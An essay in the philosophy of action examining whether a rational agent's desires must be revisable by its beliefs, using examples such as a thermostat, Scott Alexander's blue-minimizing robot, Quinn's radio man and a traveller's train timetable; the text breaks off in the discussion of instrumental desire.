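# Must desires be open to change by beliefs? Goals, information and rational agency

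## What beliefs and desires are, and four ways a belief can change a desire

Belief-desire psychology is the view that people act as they do because of what they want together with what they believe. For example, Ruth comes home to a cold house and turns up the thermostat because she wants the house to be warm and believes that turning up the thermostat will warm it. The explanation needs both the desire and the belief. Ruth would leave the thermostat alone if she thought the boiler was broken, or if she liked the cold.

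In this scheme, desires set the agent's goals. Petersson, who wrote a book-length study of it, therefore gives beliefs the subordinate role of guiding the agent towards those goals. This leaves open what effect, if any, beliefs can have on the goals themselves. According to one claim, a desire plays a part in rational action only if the agent's beliefs can change what it is a desire for, because a goal that no information could affect would drive behaviour much as a spring drives a clock. To judge this claim, we need to know what a desire is and what it takes to change one.

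### What a desire is

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory ties desire to action. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This is too broad, because a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. The usual fix adds belief, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The woman no longer counts as wanting to stutter, because she is not disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to make her stutter.

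A case from the philosopher Dennis Stampe is a problem even for the repaired version. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and the thought unnerves him so much that he serves that way. He does what he believes will produce a double fault, though he does not want one. A belief can evidently influence how someone acts without giving them a reason to act that way.

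Some philosophers define belief and desire as a pair. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which asks in part whether AI agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires, quotes a well-known version by Robert Stalnaker. In his version, someone desires that P when she is inclined to act in ways that would tend to make P true if her beliefs were true. She believes that P when she is inclined to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true. Because each definition uses the other, no single act reveals a desire on its own. Ruth's turn of the dial is explained equally well by a wish for warmth and a belief that clockwise means hotter, or by a wish for cold and a belief that clockwise means colder.

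According to rival theories, the essential feature of desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, an appearance of goodness, a pull on the attention or a role in reward-based learning. The action-based theory requires less of a creature's inner life than most of these, so it is a convenient starting point for cases ranging from people to rats to machines. A goal representation is any inner state, in a person, an animal or a machine, that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. The term is useful here because it leaves open which of them have desires.

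A desire's content is what it is a desire for, which on most theories is a state of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She might get a cup and not drink it, drink one soon, or drink one years from now. Presumably only drinking one soon would satisfy her, so the word "tea" doesn't fully specify the content of her desire. Changing a desire's content therefore means changing which states of affairs would satisfy it. A desire can also change in strength while its content stays the same. If Ruth minds the cold less after a good dinner, she still wants the same thing. A desire's transformability is the openness of its content to change by the agent's beliefs.

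### Direction of fit

A belief and a desire can have the same content. Ruth can believe that the house is warm, and she can want it to be. Philosophers commonly explain the difference by "direction of fit", a term from John Searle. A belief should match the world, while the aim of a desire is to make the world match it. The term draws on an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping from a list and a detective following him to write down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* draws the same contrast between intentions and beliefs, comparing an intention to an architect's blueprint and a belief to a sketch of a finished building.

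Michael Smith tried to turn the metaphor into a definition. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and dispose the person to bring p about. When Ruth sees that the thermometer reads 14 degrees, she stops believing that the house is warm but still wants it to be, so she goes to turn up the thermostat.

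Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that Smith's definition fails on any reading of "perception". If having the perception that not-p includes believing that not-p, Smith has used belief to define belief. If the perception is only an appearance, the definition gives wrong results. For example, drivers on a hot, dry road see what look like puddles, but experienced drivers are not at all inclined to stop believing that the road is dry. The definition also gives wrong results for desires. Sue wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win until they start to lose, and then she wants some other team to win. Her original desire disappears when the facts go against it, which is supposed to happen only to beliefs. Sobel and Copp think that rewriting the account in terms of how beliefs and desires ought to behave would meet the same difficulty.

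They have a good case against direction of fit as an analysis of belief and desire, though it is still a useful reminder of how the two usually differ. Its more important limitation here is that it settles little about which beliefs can change a desire. Even if a desire for p outlasts the discovery that p is not yet so, it may not outlast other discoveries. For example, Ruth's wish for a warm house survives the news that the house is cold, but direction of fit doesn't settle whether it would survive the news that the heating is making her daughter ill.

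### Hume on reason and passion

The classic argument that desires are not subject to reason comes from David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he calls reason the "slave of the passions". This reverses the common view he starts from, that passion and reason fight for control of a person and that virtue consists in siding with reason. G. J. Mattey's commentary on the section, also titled *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces that view back at least to Plato's *Republic* and then through the Stoics. Hume used "passion" broadly, and in *Of liberty and necessity* he lists desire and aversion among the passions, along with grief, joy, hope and fear.

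Hume held this because he thought a desire, unlike a belief, has no "representative quality", meaning that it is not a copy of anything. A belief about the temperature of the hall can be false because it is meant to report something. Wanting the hall to be warm reports nothing, so it cannot be true or false, and reason, which concerns truth and falsehood, does not apply to it. On Smith's reading, Hume thought that people who call a desire unreasonable are criticising only the beliefs it came from.

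A final desire (also called "intrinsic" or "telic") is a desire for something for its own sake. An instrumental desire is a desire for something because one believes it is a means to something else one wants. A desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. Humeans, as philosophers now use the name, hold that beliefs alone do not motivate and that final desires are not open to rational criticism. They do allow rational criticism of a poor choice of means, or of desires that clash with one another.

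### Four ways to change a desire

Suppose that Ruth wants a warm house for its own sake. Information can bear on what she wants in at least four ways.

A belief can give her a new desire for a means. She reads that most of the heat escapes through the attic, and she comes to want insulation, which she had never thought about before. Few philosophers find this puzzling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, a rational person may do this reasoning unconsciously, and her new desire is stronger the more she wants warmth and the more useful insulation seems. An opponent of the transformability claim can accept all of this and reply that the belief has only combined with her desire for warmth, which has not changed.

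A belief can also make a vague end more specific. Ruth has never settled what would count as a warm house, though when she thought about it, she thought of a number on a thermometer. Then she learns that cold walls and moving air can make a room feel chilly even at 21 degrees, and she now wants still air and walls that are warm to the touch. These are what the warmth of this house would consist in, whereas insulation is a means to it. Philosophers call a desire like this a "realizer" desire. The encyclopedia's example is a person who wants to be tolerant and so wants not to shout at a drunk outside the window, since keeping quiet is part of being tolerant.

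Ruth's old desire may have become more exact, or it may have stayed vague while a more exact one appeared beside it. The two descriptions differ in what would satisfy her. A house at 21 degrees with icy walls and a draught would give her something she wanted if she still has the vague desire, but nothing she wanted if that desire has narrowed. Quite possibly, the first description fits some people and the second fits others.

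A belief can also cancel a desire. Ruth is on a train, wanting her house to be warm when she arrives, when a neighbour calls to say that it burned down that afternoon. Her desire assumed that the house existed. She may still wish that things were otherwise, but on an action-based theory, a wish she is not disposed to act on is hardly a desire. The news differs in kind from a low thermometer reading, which would prompt her to heat the house, because her desire no longer has an object.

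*Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire* (Jian, 2020) starts from the fact that even most Humeans deny that desires based on false beliefs give people reasons to act. Suppose you want the liquid in a glass because you think it is gin, but it is petrol. If you want the drink only as a means, the Humean can say that you have chosen a bad means. It is harder to say what is wrong if you want it for its own sake. One answer, which Jian finds in David Sobel and Peter Railton, is that such a desire does not reflect how you would feel about what is really in the glass. Jian replies that the drinker still wants to fetch a glass of gin, but this glass could never satisfy that desire, just as South America could never satisfy the sixteenth-century explorers' desire to discover the golden kingdom of El Dorado. Jian concludes that rationality forbids desires whose content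 makes them infeasible, and argues that this rule is already part of the Humeans' own idea of what desires are for.

A few philosophers, including Chris Heathwood and Eden Lin, dispute the first step of Jian's argument. They think misinformed desires do provide reasons, though a person's other desires will often outweigh them. Jian's argument also concerns which desires should influence what one does, and a desire that should have no influence might still persist. The argument does at least use premises that Humeans accept to add cancellation to the things a rational agent's beliefs should be able to bring about.

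In the last way, which is the contested one, a belief changes what someone wants for its own sake. Ruth insulates the attic, seals the windows and spends a winter in the warm house she had wanted for years. She notices that she is no happier. She enjoys only the evenings when friends come round, whatever the temperature, and by spring she has stopped caring about warmth and cares about company. Elijah Millgram's Harvard dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, defends such reasoning. It argues that attending to pleasure is a way to find out which things are worth wanting for themselves. Learning what the things one wants are really like can also show that they are incompatible, and then reason requires some change in those desires.

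A Humean will say that Ruth wanted enjoyment all along, mistook warmth for a means to it, and has now corrected the mistake. That may be right, but a Humean can explain any change of final desire this way by supposing a deeper desire behind it. The explanation is weak without independent evidence that the deeper desire existed. If Ruth used to keep the house warm even on evenings when she knew she would enjoy herself more elsewhere, that is evidence against it.

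Other writers give belief an even more direct role. According to Velleman (1988), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if the person would have it after vividly representing the relevant information. Michael Smith proposed that someone who believes she would want a thing if she were rational tends to acquire an intrinsic desire for it. *Desire and motivation*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, gives the example of a person whose belief that she is morally obliged to give $200 to Oxfam directly produces the desire to give it. In the last two cases, a Humean can look for an earlier desire, to be rational in Smith's case and to do what is right in the Oxfam case, and can treat the new desire as a product of it.

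### The weak, middle and strong thesis

The claim that a rational agent's desires must be open to change by its beliefs has three versions, which differ in strength depending on which of these changes they require.

- *Weak thesis:* to be rational, an agent's beliefs must be able to produce desires for means.
- *Middle thesis:* they must also be able to specify a vague desire and to cancel one whose presupposition proves false.
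- *Strong thesis:* they must, besides all this, be able to revise final desires.

Anything that refutes the weak thesis also refutes the other two, but evidence for the weak thesis doesn't support the strong one. Humeans can accept the weak thesis and, if Jian is right, the part of the middle thesis about cancelling. They must reject the strong thesis because they see nothing irrational in having final desires that no discovery could change.

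All three theses are about whether a person's desires can change in response to her beliefs. A woman who wants the same things at eighty as at twenty may therefore meet even the strong thesis, provided that the right discovery would have changed what she wanted. The beliefs may be true or false. Parfit (2001) distinguishes what a person has reason to want, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for her to want, which depends on her beliefs. Even if the neighbour who telephoned Ruth was mistaken and the house is standing, it was rational for Ruth to stop wanting it to be warm that evening.

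The belief must also change the desire in the right way. The theses require sensitivity to practical information, which is information that bears on what to do or on what is worth wanting. Sue's belief that the 49ers are losing removes a desire, but their losing is no reason to want them to lose. The belief affects her in roughly the way the thought of a double fault affects Stampe's tennis player.

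The claim that rationality requires a particular capacity is easier to refute than to establish. One clearly rational agent without the capacity would refute it. A device that lacks the capacity and is plainly not rational is much weaker evidence for the claim, because such devices usually lack many other capacities too.

### Impressibility and expressiveness

A desire can resist change for two different reasons, and the thermostat dial on Ruth's wall illustrates both. In this example, the dial is the goal representation and Ruth supplies the beliefs. When she learns that her mother, who is coming to stay, gets cold easily, she turns the dial from 19 to 21, so what she has learned changes the goal. This report uses "impressibility" as a working label for the capacity of a goal representation to be changed by what the agent comes to believe. Without Ruth, the dial would have no impressibility,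 because the thermostat's own thermometer switches the boiler on and off but never moves the dial.

Next Ruth learns that the house will be empty until six each day. She now wants it to be warm when someone is home. The dial turns as easily as before, but it can only store a temperature, so Ruth has to remember the condition herself and walk to the hall twice a day. Expressiveness, also a working label, is the range of contents that a goal representation can hold and so pass on to action. Human desires have a wide range of contents, including conditional ones that the dial cannot store, such as wanting a beer later if one is not too tired.

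Neither property guarantees the other. A controller built with a detailed timetable for every room, sealed so that nobody could alter it, would be highly expressive but not impressible at all. Ruth's dial, with her hand on it, moves with every piece of news but can record very little of what the news was. The middle thesis requires some of both, because a belief can make a vague goal more exact only if the goal representation can express the more exact version. Cancelling a goal requires less, since an "off" position would be enough if something the agent believes could turn the dial to it.

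## A thermostat and a man who turns on radios

Ruth's thermostat keeps working when she is away. *The Road to Wanting*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the simplest kind of thermostat. It contains two thin strips of different metals welded together, which bend when heated because the metals expand by different amounts. When they bend to one curvature, say at 70 degrees Fahrenheit, they turn on the heater, and at another, say at 74, they turn on the air conditioning. The device stores no number for the temperature, but it keeps the house within a narrow temperature range in many conditions, which is a little like wanting the house to be warm.

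If the device has a goal representation at all, it is the position of the switches, which has no more impressibility than Ruth's dial has without Ruth. The bending metal functions roughly like a belief, because it varies with the room's temperature. But no fact about the house, not even that nobody lives there any more, could change the temperature the device aims at.

This may seem to explain why nobody calls a thermostat rational, and to show that nothing else with the same defect could be rational either. The argument for this view has four steps. It is a reconstruction, since none of the philosophers discussed below sets it out in this form.

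1. In rational action, the agent's information guides what it does, by way of how the information bears on its goals.
2. Beliefs alone set no goals.
3. So information can guide action only by reaching the state that does set them.
4. So that state must be able to take on content from the agent's beliefs.

The thermostat illustrates step 2. If Ruth removed the switches, the metal would still bend with the temperature, but it would heat nothing. Humeans accept step 2, so if step 4 covers final desires, the argument leads from a premise they accept to a conclusion they reject.

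Other philosophers would stop at step 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some, including John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, think that judging something to be good can lead a person to act without any prior desire. If so, information about what is good could guide action without first affecting a desire, and step 3 would not follow.

The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4, because "reaching" could mean two things. When Ruth believes that turning the dial will warm the house, her belief combines with her wish for warmth to make her turn it, but the wish doesn't change. If that counts as reaching the wish, step 3 is plausible but step 4 doesn't follow. If information reaches a desire only by changing its content, step 4 follows but steps 1 and 2 don't support step 3. This is the combination reply, and the thermostat example doesn't answer it. A thermostat has no beliefs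 about means that could combine with its target. That lack, rather than its fixed switches, may explain why it isn't rational.

### The blue-minimizing robot

A better test would be a machine that has a lot of information but can't use it. Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes one. The robot moves forward a set distance, sweeps its camera across the scene and computes the average red, green and blue values of the image. Whenever the blue value passes a threshold, it fires a laser at that part of the scene and moves on. Anyone watching would say its goal was to rid the world of blue things.

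Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector throws a blue hologram. Each time it enters, it ignores the projector and fires uselessly at the hologram. If someone covers the camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot starts shooting yellow things. It does nothing to stop the person fitting the lens, unless that person is wearing blue. Alexander then gives the robot human-level intelligence in a side module, which cannot access the program and can learn about the robot only by watching what it does. He teaches it exactly how hologram projectors work. The robot goes on shooting at the hologram, while the module may feel horrified and ashamed.

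The robot is good evidence for step 1. Its behaviour in the hologram room is stupid, and the obvious explanation is that its knowledge of projectors doesn't affect what it does. But an engineer could repair it by letting the module aim the laser, and the robot would then burn the projector and take off the lens. It would destroy blue things quite sensibly, although no information had changed its goal of destroying them. The robot therefore gives some support to the weak thesis and none to the middle or strong one. Even the support for the weak thesis is limited, because the repaired module only has to choose means, and it may not need to form a new desire for each one.

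On Alexander's own view, the robot has no goal, and so no goal that is closed to its information. He thinks it was a mistake to call it a blue-minimizer, because it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The goal belonged to the people who built it, who might have wanted to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai proposed a robot that behaves in the same way, but whose shots result from a goal and a prediction. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will turn it some other colour. Its utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, counts blue cells as bad. Wei Dai then asked what this robot actually wants, given that the world is not such a grid.

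This version is more useful to the defender of transformability. Suppose the robot learned that there are no cells, only surfaces that reflect light differently at noon and at dusk. With this better picture of the world, it would have nothing to shoot at unless something could restate its goal in terms of surfaces or cancel that goal. The middle thesis requires those changes. Another commenter thought people have a resource the robot lacks. If asked what he wanted after such an upheaval, he might answer that he had some guesses but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself.

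A third commenter guessed that the robot wants only to reduce the number of blue cells in its current model, and that it would refuse any translation of this goal into a better model. That may be right, in which case the robot would be rather like Jian's explorers looking for El Dorado, except that it would have been told that El Dorado doesn't exist. This is some reason to accept the middle thesis, but only for agents whose picture of the world can change that much.

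### Quinn's radio man

The philosopher Warren Quinn invented the best-known case of someone with an apparently pointless goal in his essay "Putting Rationality in Its Place". He imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. The state consists only of this disposition, and he doesn't turn the radios on in order to hear music, news or anything else.

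Quinn thinks this state gives the man no reason to turn on a radio, even one within easy reach. It may help to explain why he turns on a particular radio, but it doesn't make doing so sensible. In Quinn's view, a state that merely disposes someone to act can't justify acting. The person must also think that the action, or its result, would be good or would help him to avoid something bad. Quinn leaves open whether the state is a desire, because he isn't sure.

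Quinn is therefore making a claim about reasons, which is different from claiming that no information can affect the man's goal. In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss accept Quinn's verdict and assume that the man's beliefs and other desires influence what he does. He will enter a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. If someone tells him there is a radio upstairs, he will presumably go upstairs. Information guides him much as it guides anyone else, and he may well satisfy the weak thesis.

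Two changes to the example separate the two claims further. Suppose first that the man feels drawn to the idea of radios being on, and that no discovery could remove the feeling. Smithies and Weiss would say he now has some reason to turn them on. They think basic desires, which do not rest on any further reason, are "unmoved movers" of practical reasoning. Such desires can support an action without needing support themselves, and are neither rational nor irrational.

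Now suppose he feels nothing, as in the original story, but his disposition is easy to change. It disappears whenever he learns that a radio is an antique, or that a baby is asleep next door. When the disposition is present, he still sees nothing good in turning on a radio, so Quinn's complaint still applies. On both Quinn's account and Smithies and Weiss's, the radio man can have the same problem however open his disposition is to information.

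Smithies and Weiss also give an argument where Quinn relied on intuition. They hold that someone has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has one. When the radio man reflects, he finds that he doesn't feel like listening, doesn't enjoy turning the knob and benefits nobody by it. He can't find the disposition by looking inward, and has to infer it from his own behaviour, as the robot's side module did. They think he lacks any feeling of attraction.

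Here they disagree with Quinn, who required a thought about goodness for a reason to act. A hungry animal has a reason to look for food although it has no concept of the good. And if the radio man came to believe, for no good reason, that turning on radios was worthwhile, that belief would not give him a reason to do it.

A defender of transformability might reply that the man's disposition doesn't respond to his own reflection. He concludes that there is nothing good about turning on radios, which is clearly practical information, and then he turns on the next one. If his disposition would survive every such conclusion, it is closed in the way that the strong thesis forbids. But Quinn doesn't say that it would, and ordinary people have stubborn desires too. As Smithies and Weiss point out, someone can feel attracted to a thing she knows to be worthless.

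There is also an older objection to treating openness as a test of a good desire. *Irrational Desires* (Hubin 1991) defends a neo-Humean view on which any basic desire that can logically be satisfied counts in favour of acting on it, even if the person would do well to get rid of it. On this view, if the radio man's state is a basic desire, he has at least a slight reason to turn on radios.

Hubin argues against Richard Brandt's view that a rational desire must survive vivid attention to the relevant facts. You might no longer want to spend your life with someone if you knew every thought they had ever had, or want to eat tripe if you vividly appreciated where it comes from. Hubin thinks this gives you no reason to leave the person or change your dinner plans, since the desire may vanish only because you are insecure or squeamish.

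These examples count against at least a simple version of the strong thesis. A man whose taste for tripe survives a visit to the slaughterhouse is no less rational than one who loses his appetite there. A defender of the thesis must require final desires to respond to the right discoveries, and explain which discoveries are the right ones without assuming that some final desires are mistaken. The radio man seemed to have a mistaken final desire, but if Smithies and Weiss are right, his state is not a desire.

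The man's beliefs about radios guide his movements by combining with his disposition to turn radios on, which those beliefs don't change. If that is enough for his information to guide him, step 3 of the argument can be true of him while step 4 is false. The reasons philosophers give for denying that he is rational concern value and feeling, and step 4 is about neither, so they don't explain why he would fail to be a counterexample.

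### Desire as a disposition to act

Michael Smith defends the version of the action-based theory of desire that adds belief. By its standard the radio man's state seems to be a desire, and Smith accepts this. In his reply to Quinn in *Four Objections to the Standard Story of Action (and Four Replies)* (2012), quoted in the blog post *Detailing the Dispositional Theory of Desire* (2018), Smith argues that whether the man's urge has any effect depends on whether he believes there are radios nearby that he can operate, and on whether he has stronger dispositions against it. For example, if someone threatens to shoot him for touching a radio, his urge will conflict with his desire to stay alive.

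This distinguishes the radio man from the blue-minimizing robot, whose knowledge never affects where it aims, and from the woman who stutters. It doesn't distinguish him from someone who turns on a radio because she loves the sound of it, since she meets the same two conditions. Smith locates that difference in what people like. He observed in 2011 that people who are disposed to make things a certain way generally like it when things are that way, whereas the radio man wouldn't like it when radios are on.

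Smithies and Weiss think this view is close but relies on the wrong feeling. A person can look forward to a retirement that will bore her, or enjoy a party she dreaded. Attraction to a prospect is therefore different from pleasure in the result, and Smithies and Weiss think reasons come from the attraction. On either view, the dispositional account can't distinguish the two people unless it adds something about how they feel.

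*Detailing the Dispositional Theory of Desire* objects that Smith has conceded the point. If the radio man would leave a radio alone for $1,000 but not for $10, there must be some price at which he would switch, and having such a price shows that he values turning on radios, which Quinn thought he did not. But the price may show only how strong his urge is. Someone who can suppress a cough with effort might do so for $1,000 but not for $10, and it would be odd to conclude that she values coughing.

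The same post has a more realistic example of behaviour that ignores information. For twelve years its author turned right after work to catch a bus. The city then opened a new station to the left and closed the old one. He knew this and would have told anyone who asked, but he still turned right quite a few times and walked for a while before turning back. He takes this to show that a disposition to act need not be a desire.

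That is true of the simplest dispositional theory. It isn't a problem for Smith's, because the man was not disposed to do whatever he believed would take him to the right. If a fence had blocked the path, he would hardly have looked for a way round it. His walk supports step 1, since it was foolish because information he had was not guiding him. It doesn't support step 4, because once he noticed, he corrected himself without any change in what he wanted, which was always to catch the bus home.

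Other philosophers separate the radio man from an ordinary agent by dividing desires into kinds. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from wanting it in a merely behavioural sense, where a person is disposed to try to get it. The radio man wants radios on only in the behavioural sense.

Rippon, in *On the Rational Impotence of Urges* (2014), appeals instead to whether a person identifies with an impulse. The idea comes from Harry Frankfurt, who thought that a desire gives a person the problem of whether to accept it as something to satisfy, rather than a reason. Rippon suggests that an urge we don't identify with at all has no weight. A passing urge to swallow a harmless stone is like this, but a wish for ice cream usually isn't, because ice cream is pleasant and most of us are happy to be moved by that pleasure.

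On Rippon's suggestion, beliefs would help to determine whether an urge counted for anything. A man who thought about his urge to turn on radios might well decline to identify with it, and his beliefs about radios would affect that decision. But the urge would still be an urge to turn on radios, and transformability is about whether that content can change.

Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, questions the music lover's half of the contrast. Archer accepts that desires guide people by selecting one action over another, but argues that nobody has established that this guidance is rational. It may be no better than tossing a coin. Someone with a compulsion to wash her hands for a sixth time may have a reason to do so if it will bring relief, but that reason comes from the unpleasantness of the compulsion. The radio man lacks even that reason, since nothing troubles him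 when he leaves a radio alone. If Archer is right, the music lover is in nearly the same position as he is, and information could guide someone perfectly towards what she desired without making her action rational. Step 1 would then state at most one requirement of rational action.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett would look at how well we can predict the radio man. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) compares three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as we would have to for an alarm clock full of liquid helium. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, so we expect an ordinary alarm clock to ring at the time set on its dial. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict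 that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this last strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really has beliefs, and that there is nothing more to being a believer. The strategy works on people, most mammals and chess computers. It works, more modestly, on thermostats, since we can predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature.

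Anyone who treats the blue-minimizing robot as a rational agent that wants less blue in the world will wrongly predict that it destroys the projector. We can predict every shot from its program, so the design stance is the better choice. We could rescue the first prediction by saying that the robot wants to remove whatever its camera currently registers as blue, except holograms, but Alexander compares this to drawing an over-elaborate curve through a set of points. Dennett's rules discourage it too. He tells us to begin with the desires that a thing ought to have, which for people include desires for food, comfort and the absence of pain, and to attribute a bizarre desire only if there is a special story to explain it.

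Many philosophers think Dennett's test is too generous to thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) offers a stricter one. Bennett allows us to attribute beliefs and desires only when doing so unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. But if an animal stalks, digs, climbs and waits in response to many different sights and smells, these occasions may have nothing in common except that each time the animal could do something to get food. We are then entitled to say that it wants food and believes that what it is doing will get it.

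A thermostat fails this test because one quantity controls its switches, and the robot fails because one threshold controls its laser. Wei Dai's version calculates each shot from a goal and a model, but it also fails because Bennett's test depends only on how a thing behaves, or would behave, in different surroundings.

The radio man passes the test because he might turn a knob, press a button, replace a battery or climb the stairs, and these actions are alike in being ways to get a radio turned on. This explains better than Dennett's account why the man has more in common with us than with a thermostat. But it doesn't indicate that anything is wrong with him, because someone who loves music passes in the same way.

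Dennett's test may detect a small difference. If we know that a woman wants music, we can predict which station she will choose, when she will turn the volume down and whether she will bother with a radio that picks up only the news. If we know that the radio man wants radios on, we can predict little except that he will turn them on. Dennett notes that people who can talk can form very specific desires, such as one for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. We could ask the woman what she would like to hear, and her answer might change as she learned what was on. The radio man would have no answer, because any station, or even static, would satisfy him.

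This is a difference in expressiveness, and it suggests why his goal seems so poor beside hers. It doesn't show that he is irrational, because a person might have one narrow and perfectly sensible desire, such as to stay out of the rain. Predictive success couldn't settle whether the radio man is rational either, or whether the language-model agents to which some philosophers now apply Dennett's test are. Someone who takes the intentional stance starts by assuming that the thing is rational and lowers that estimate only when predictions fail. Successful predictions show that the assumption was useful, but they don't show whether an agent could be predicted equally well if nothing it learned could change its goals.

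## Wanting the means to an end

Anna wants to see her sister, who lives a train ride away. On Friday she learns from the timetable that only the 6.40 will run on Saturday. She hates getting up early, but she now wants to catch that train. The radio man's beliefs could lead him upstairs without changing his urge, and perhaps Anna's belief about the timetable likewise guides her without changing her wish to see her sister. Yet she seems to want something that she didn't want before, and philosophers disagree about what this new desire is.

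Thomas Nagel thought that even ordinary cases of wanting the means to an end need explaining. Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, discusses Nagel's example of a thirsty man who puts a coin in a vending machine. It is easier to see how thirst could move him to drink than how it could move him to put a coin in a slot. He must also know about money and machines, and Nagel thought we still need to explain how this knowledge combines with thirst to make him act.

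### Smith's constitutive account

According to Michael Smith, Anna's desire to catch the train consists entirely of other states she has. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, quotes a 2004 passage in which Smith identifies an instrumental desire with a non-instrumental desire and a means-end belief "standing in a suitable relation". Someone who owns a left shoe and buys the matching right one now has a pair, but the pair isn't a third thing. Similarly, when Anna learned about the timetable, she came to want the train without acquiring any state except the belief. The "suitable relation" matters because she might have read the timetable for a colleague and never connected it with her sister.

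Philosophers often support this account with an argument from necessity. Necessarily, if Anna wants to see her sister, believes that catching the 6.40 train is the means to doing so, and is fully rational, then she wants to catch the train. They say the best explanation is that her desire to catch it consists in her meeting those other conditions. Cox replies that "fully rational" could mean two things. If it means that Anna conforms to the principles of rationality, the necessity holds, but wanting to catch the train is part of what makes her conform, so her conformity can't be part of what that desire consists in. Similarly, paying your taxes is part of what makes you law-abiding, so being law-abiding can't be part of what paying them consists in. If "fully rational" means only that Anna is disposed to conform, the necessity fails. The laws of nature may ensure that the disposition takes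 effect when nothing prevents it, but the argument needs a stronger connection than the laws of nature provide.

Cox still accepts Smith's conclusion because of how people gain and lose desires for means. If Anna learned that her sister would be in Spain on Saturday, she would stop wanting to catch the train. We should expect this if her desire partly consisted of the belief that the train would take her to her sister.

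### The causal account

The alternative is that Anna's wish and her belief together cause a new, separate desire. To explain why this desire vanishes when the belief does, a defender of this account has to add that it lasts only as long as its causes do. Cox thinks this extra assumption is a disadvantage. If the desires were separate states, the dependence would sometimes fail and leave "stray" instrumental desires behind, but according to Cox nobody has observed one. He also thinks a separate desire would be redundant, because anyone who wants to see her sister and believes that the train will take her there is already disposed to act as if she wanted to catch it.

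The claim about stray desires is doubtful. Suppose that on Friday evening Anna's sister mentions during a long phone call that she is flying to Spain at dawn. Anna takes this in and could repeat it if asked. But she goes on laying out her clothes, and an hour later she tells a neighbour that she wants to catch the early train. She remembers her sister's trip only when the neighbour asks why. It is natural to say that for an hour Anna wanted to catch a train that she no longer believed would take her to her sister.

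A follower of Smith could reply that only an intention survived, or that Anna had not really absorbed the news. The example is therefore not decisive, but such lapses are common and the causal account explains them easily. Cox treats the dispute as empirical and thinks a sufficiently advanced cognitive science could settle it by finding out which brain states play which roles.

### Nagel and Korsgaard on reasons

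Both accounts leave out how the situation looks to Anna. She sees that she has a reason to catch the train and wants to catch it for that reason, whereas she might simply find herself wanting chocolate. Nagel called desires like this "motivated" and described them as "arrived at by decision and after deliberation" (quoted in Smith 1988, *Reason and Desire*). Nagel and the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard are rationalists, who think that people can act because they recognise what reason requires of them. On their account, Anna's wish and her belief give her a reason, and her capacity to respond to reasons then moves her to go to the station.

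Rationalists discuss such everyday examples because they may bear on moral motivation. If Anna is motivated to catch the train by recognising a reason, even though catching it serves one of her desires, then perhaps people can also recognise moral reasons and act on them without having any desire that those actions would serve.

Nagel thought that some motivated desires have only a belief behind them. Smith objects that a belief can't be a motive, because having a motive means having a goal, and beliefs have the wrong direction of fit for that. But he allows that a belief might explain a desire rationally without motivating it. For example, if Anna believes that it is Sunday and that the library closes on Sundays, she will conclude that the library is closed. Her premises explain her conclusion, though it would be odd to call them her motive for drawing it. This helps the defender of transformability,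 who needs beliefs to change desires but not to be motives.

Anna thinks about her sister and the timetable, and hardly at all about her own desires, but this doesn't favour the rationalists. *Backgrounding desire* (1990) argues that a desire can be present in someone's decision-making without being something she deliberates about.

### Someone who is not moved

Suppose Anna wants to see her sister and believes that the 6.40 is the only way to get there, but has no inclination to catch it. She isn't tired or depressed, and nothing else tempts her to stay at home. Smith describes a man in a similar position, who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is one, but doesn't want to buy that painting. Smith calls this irrationality "of a fairly gross kind", and most people would probably say the same of Anna.

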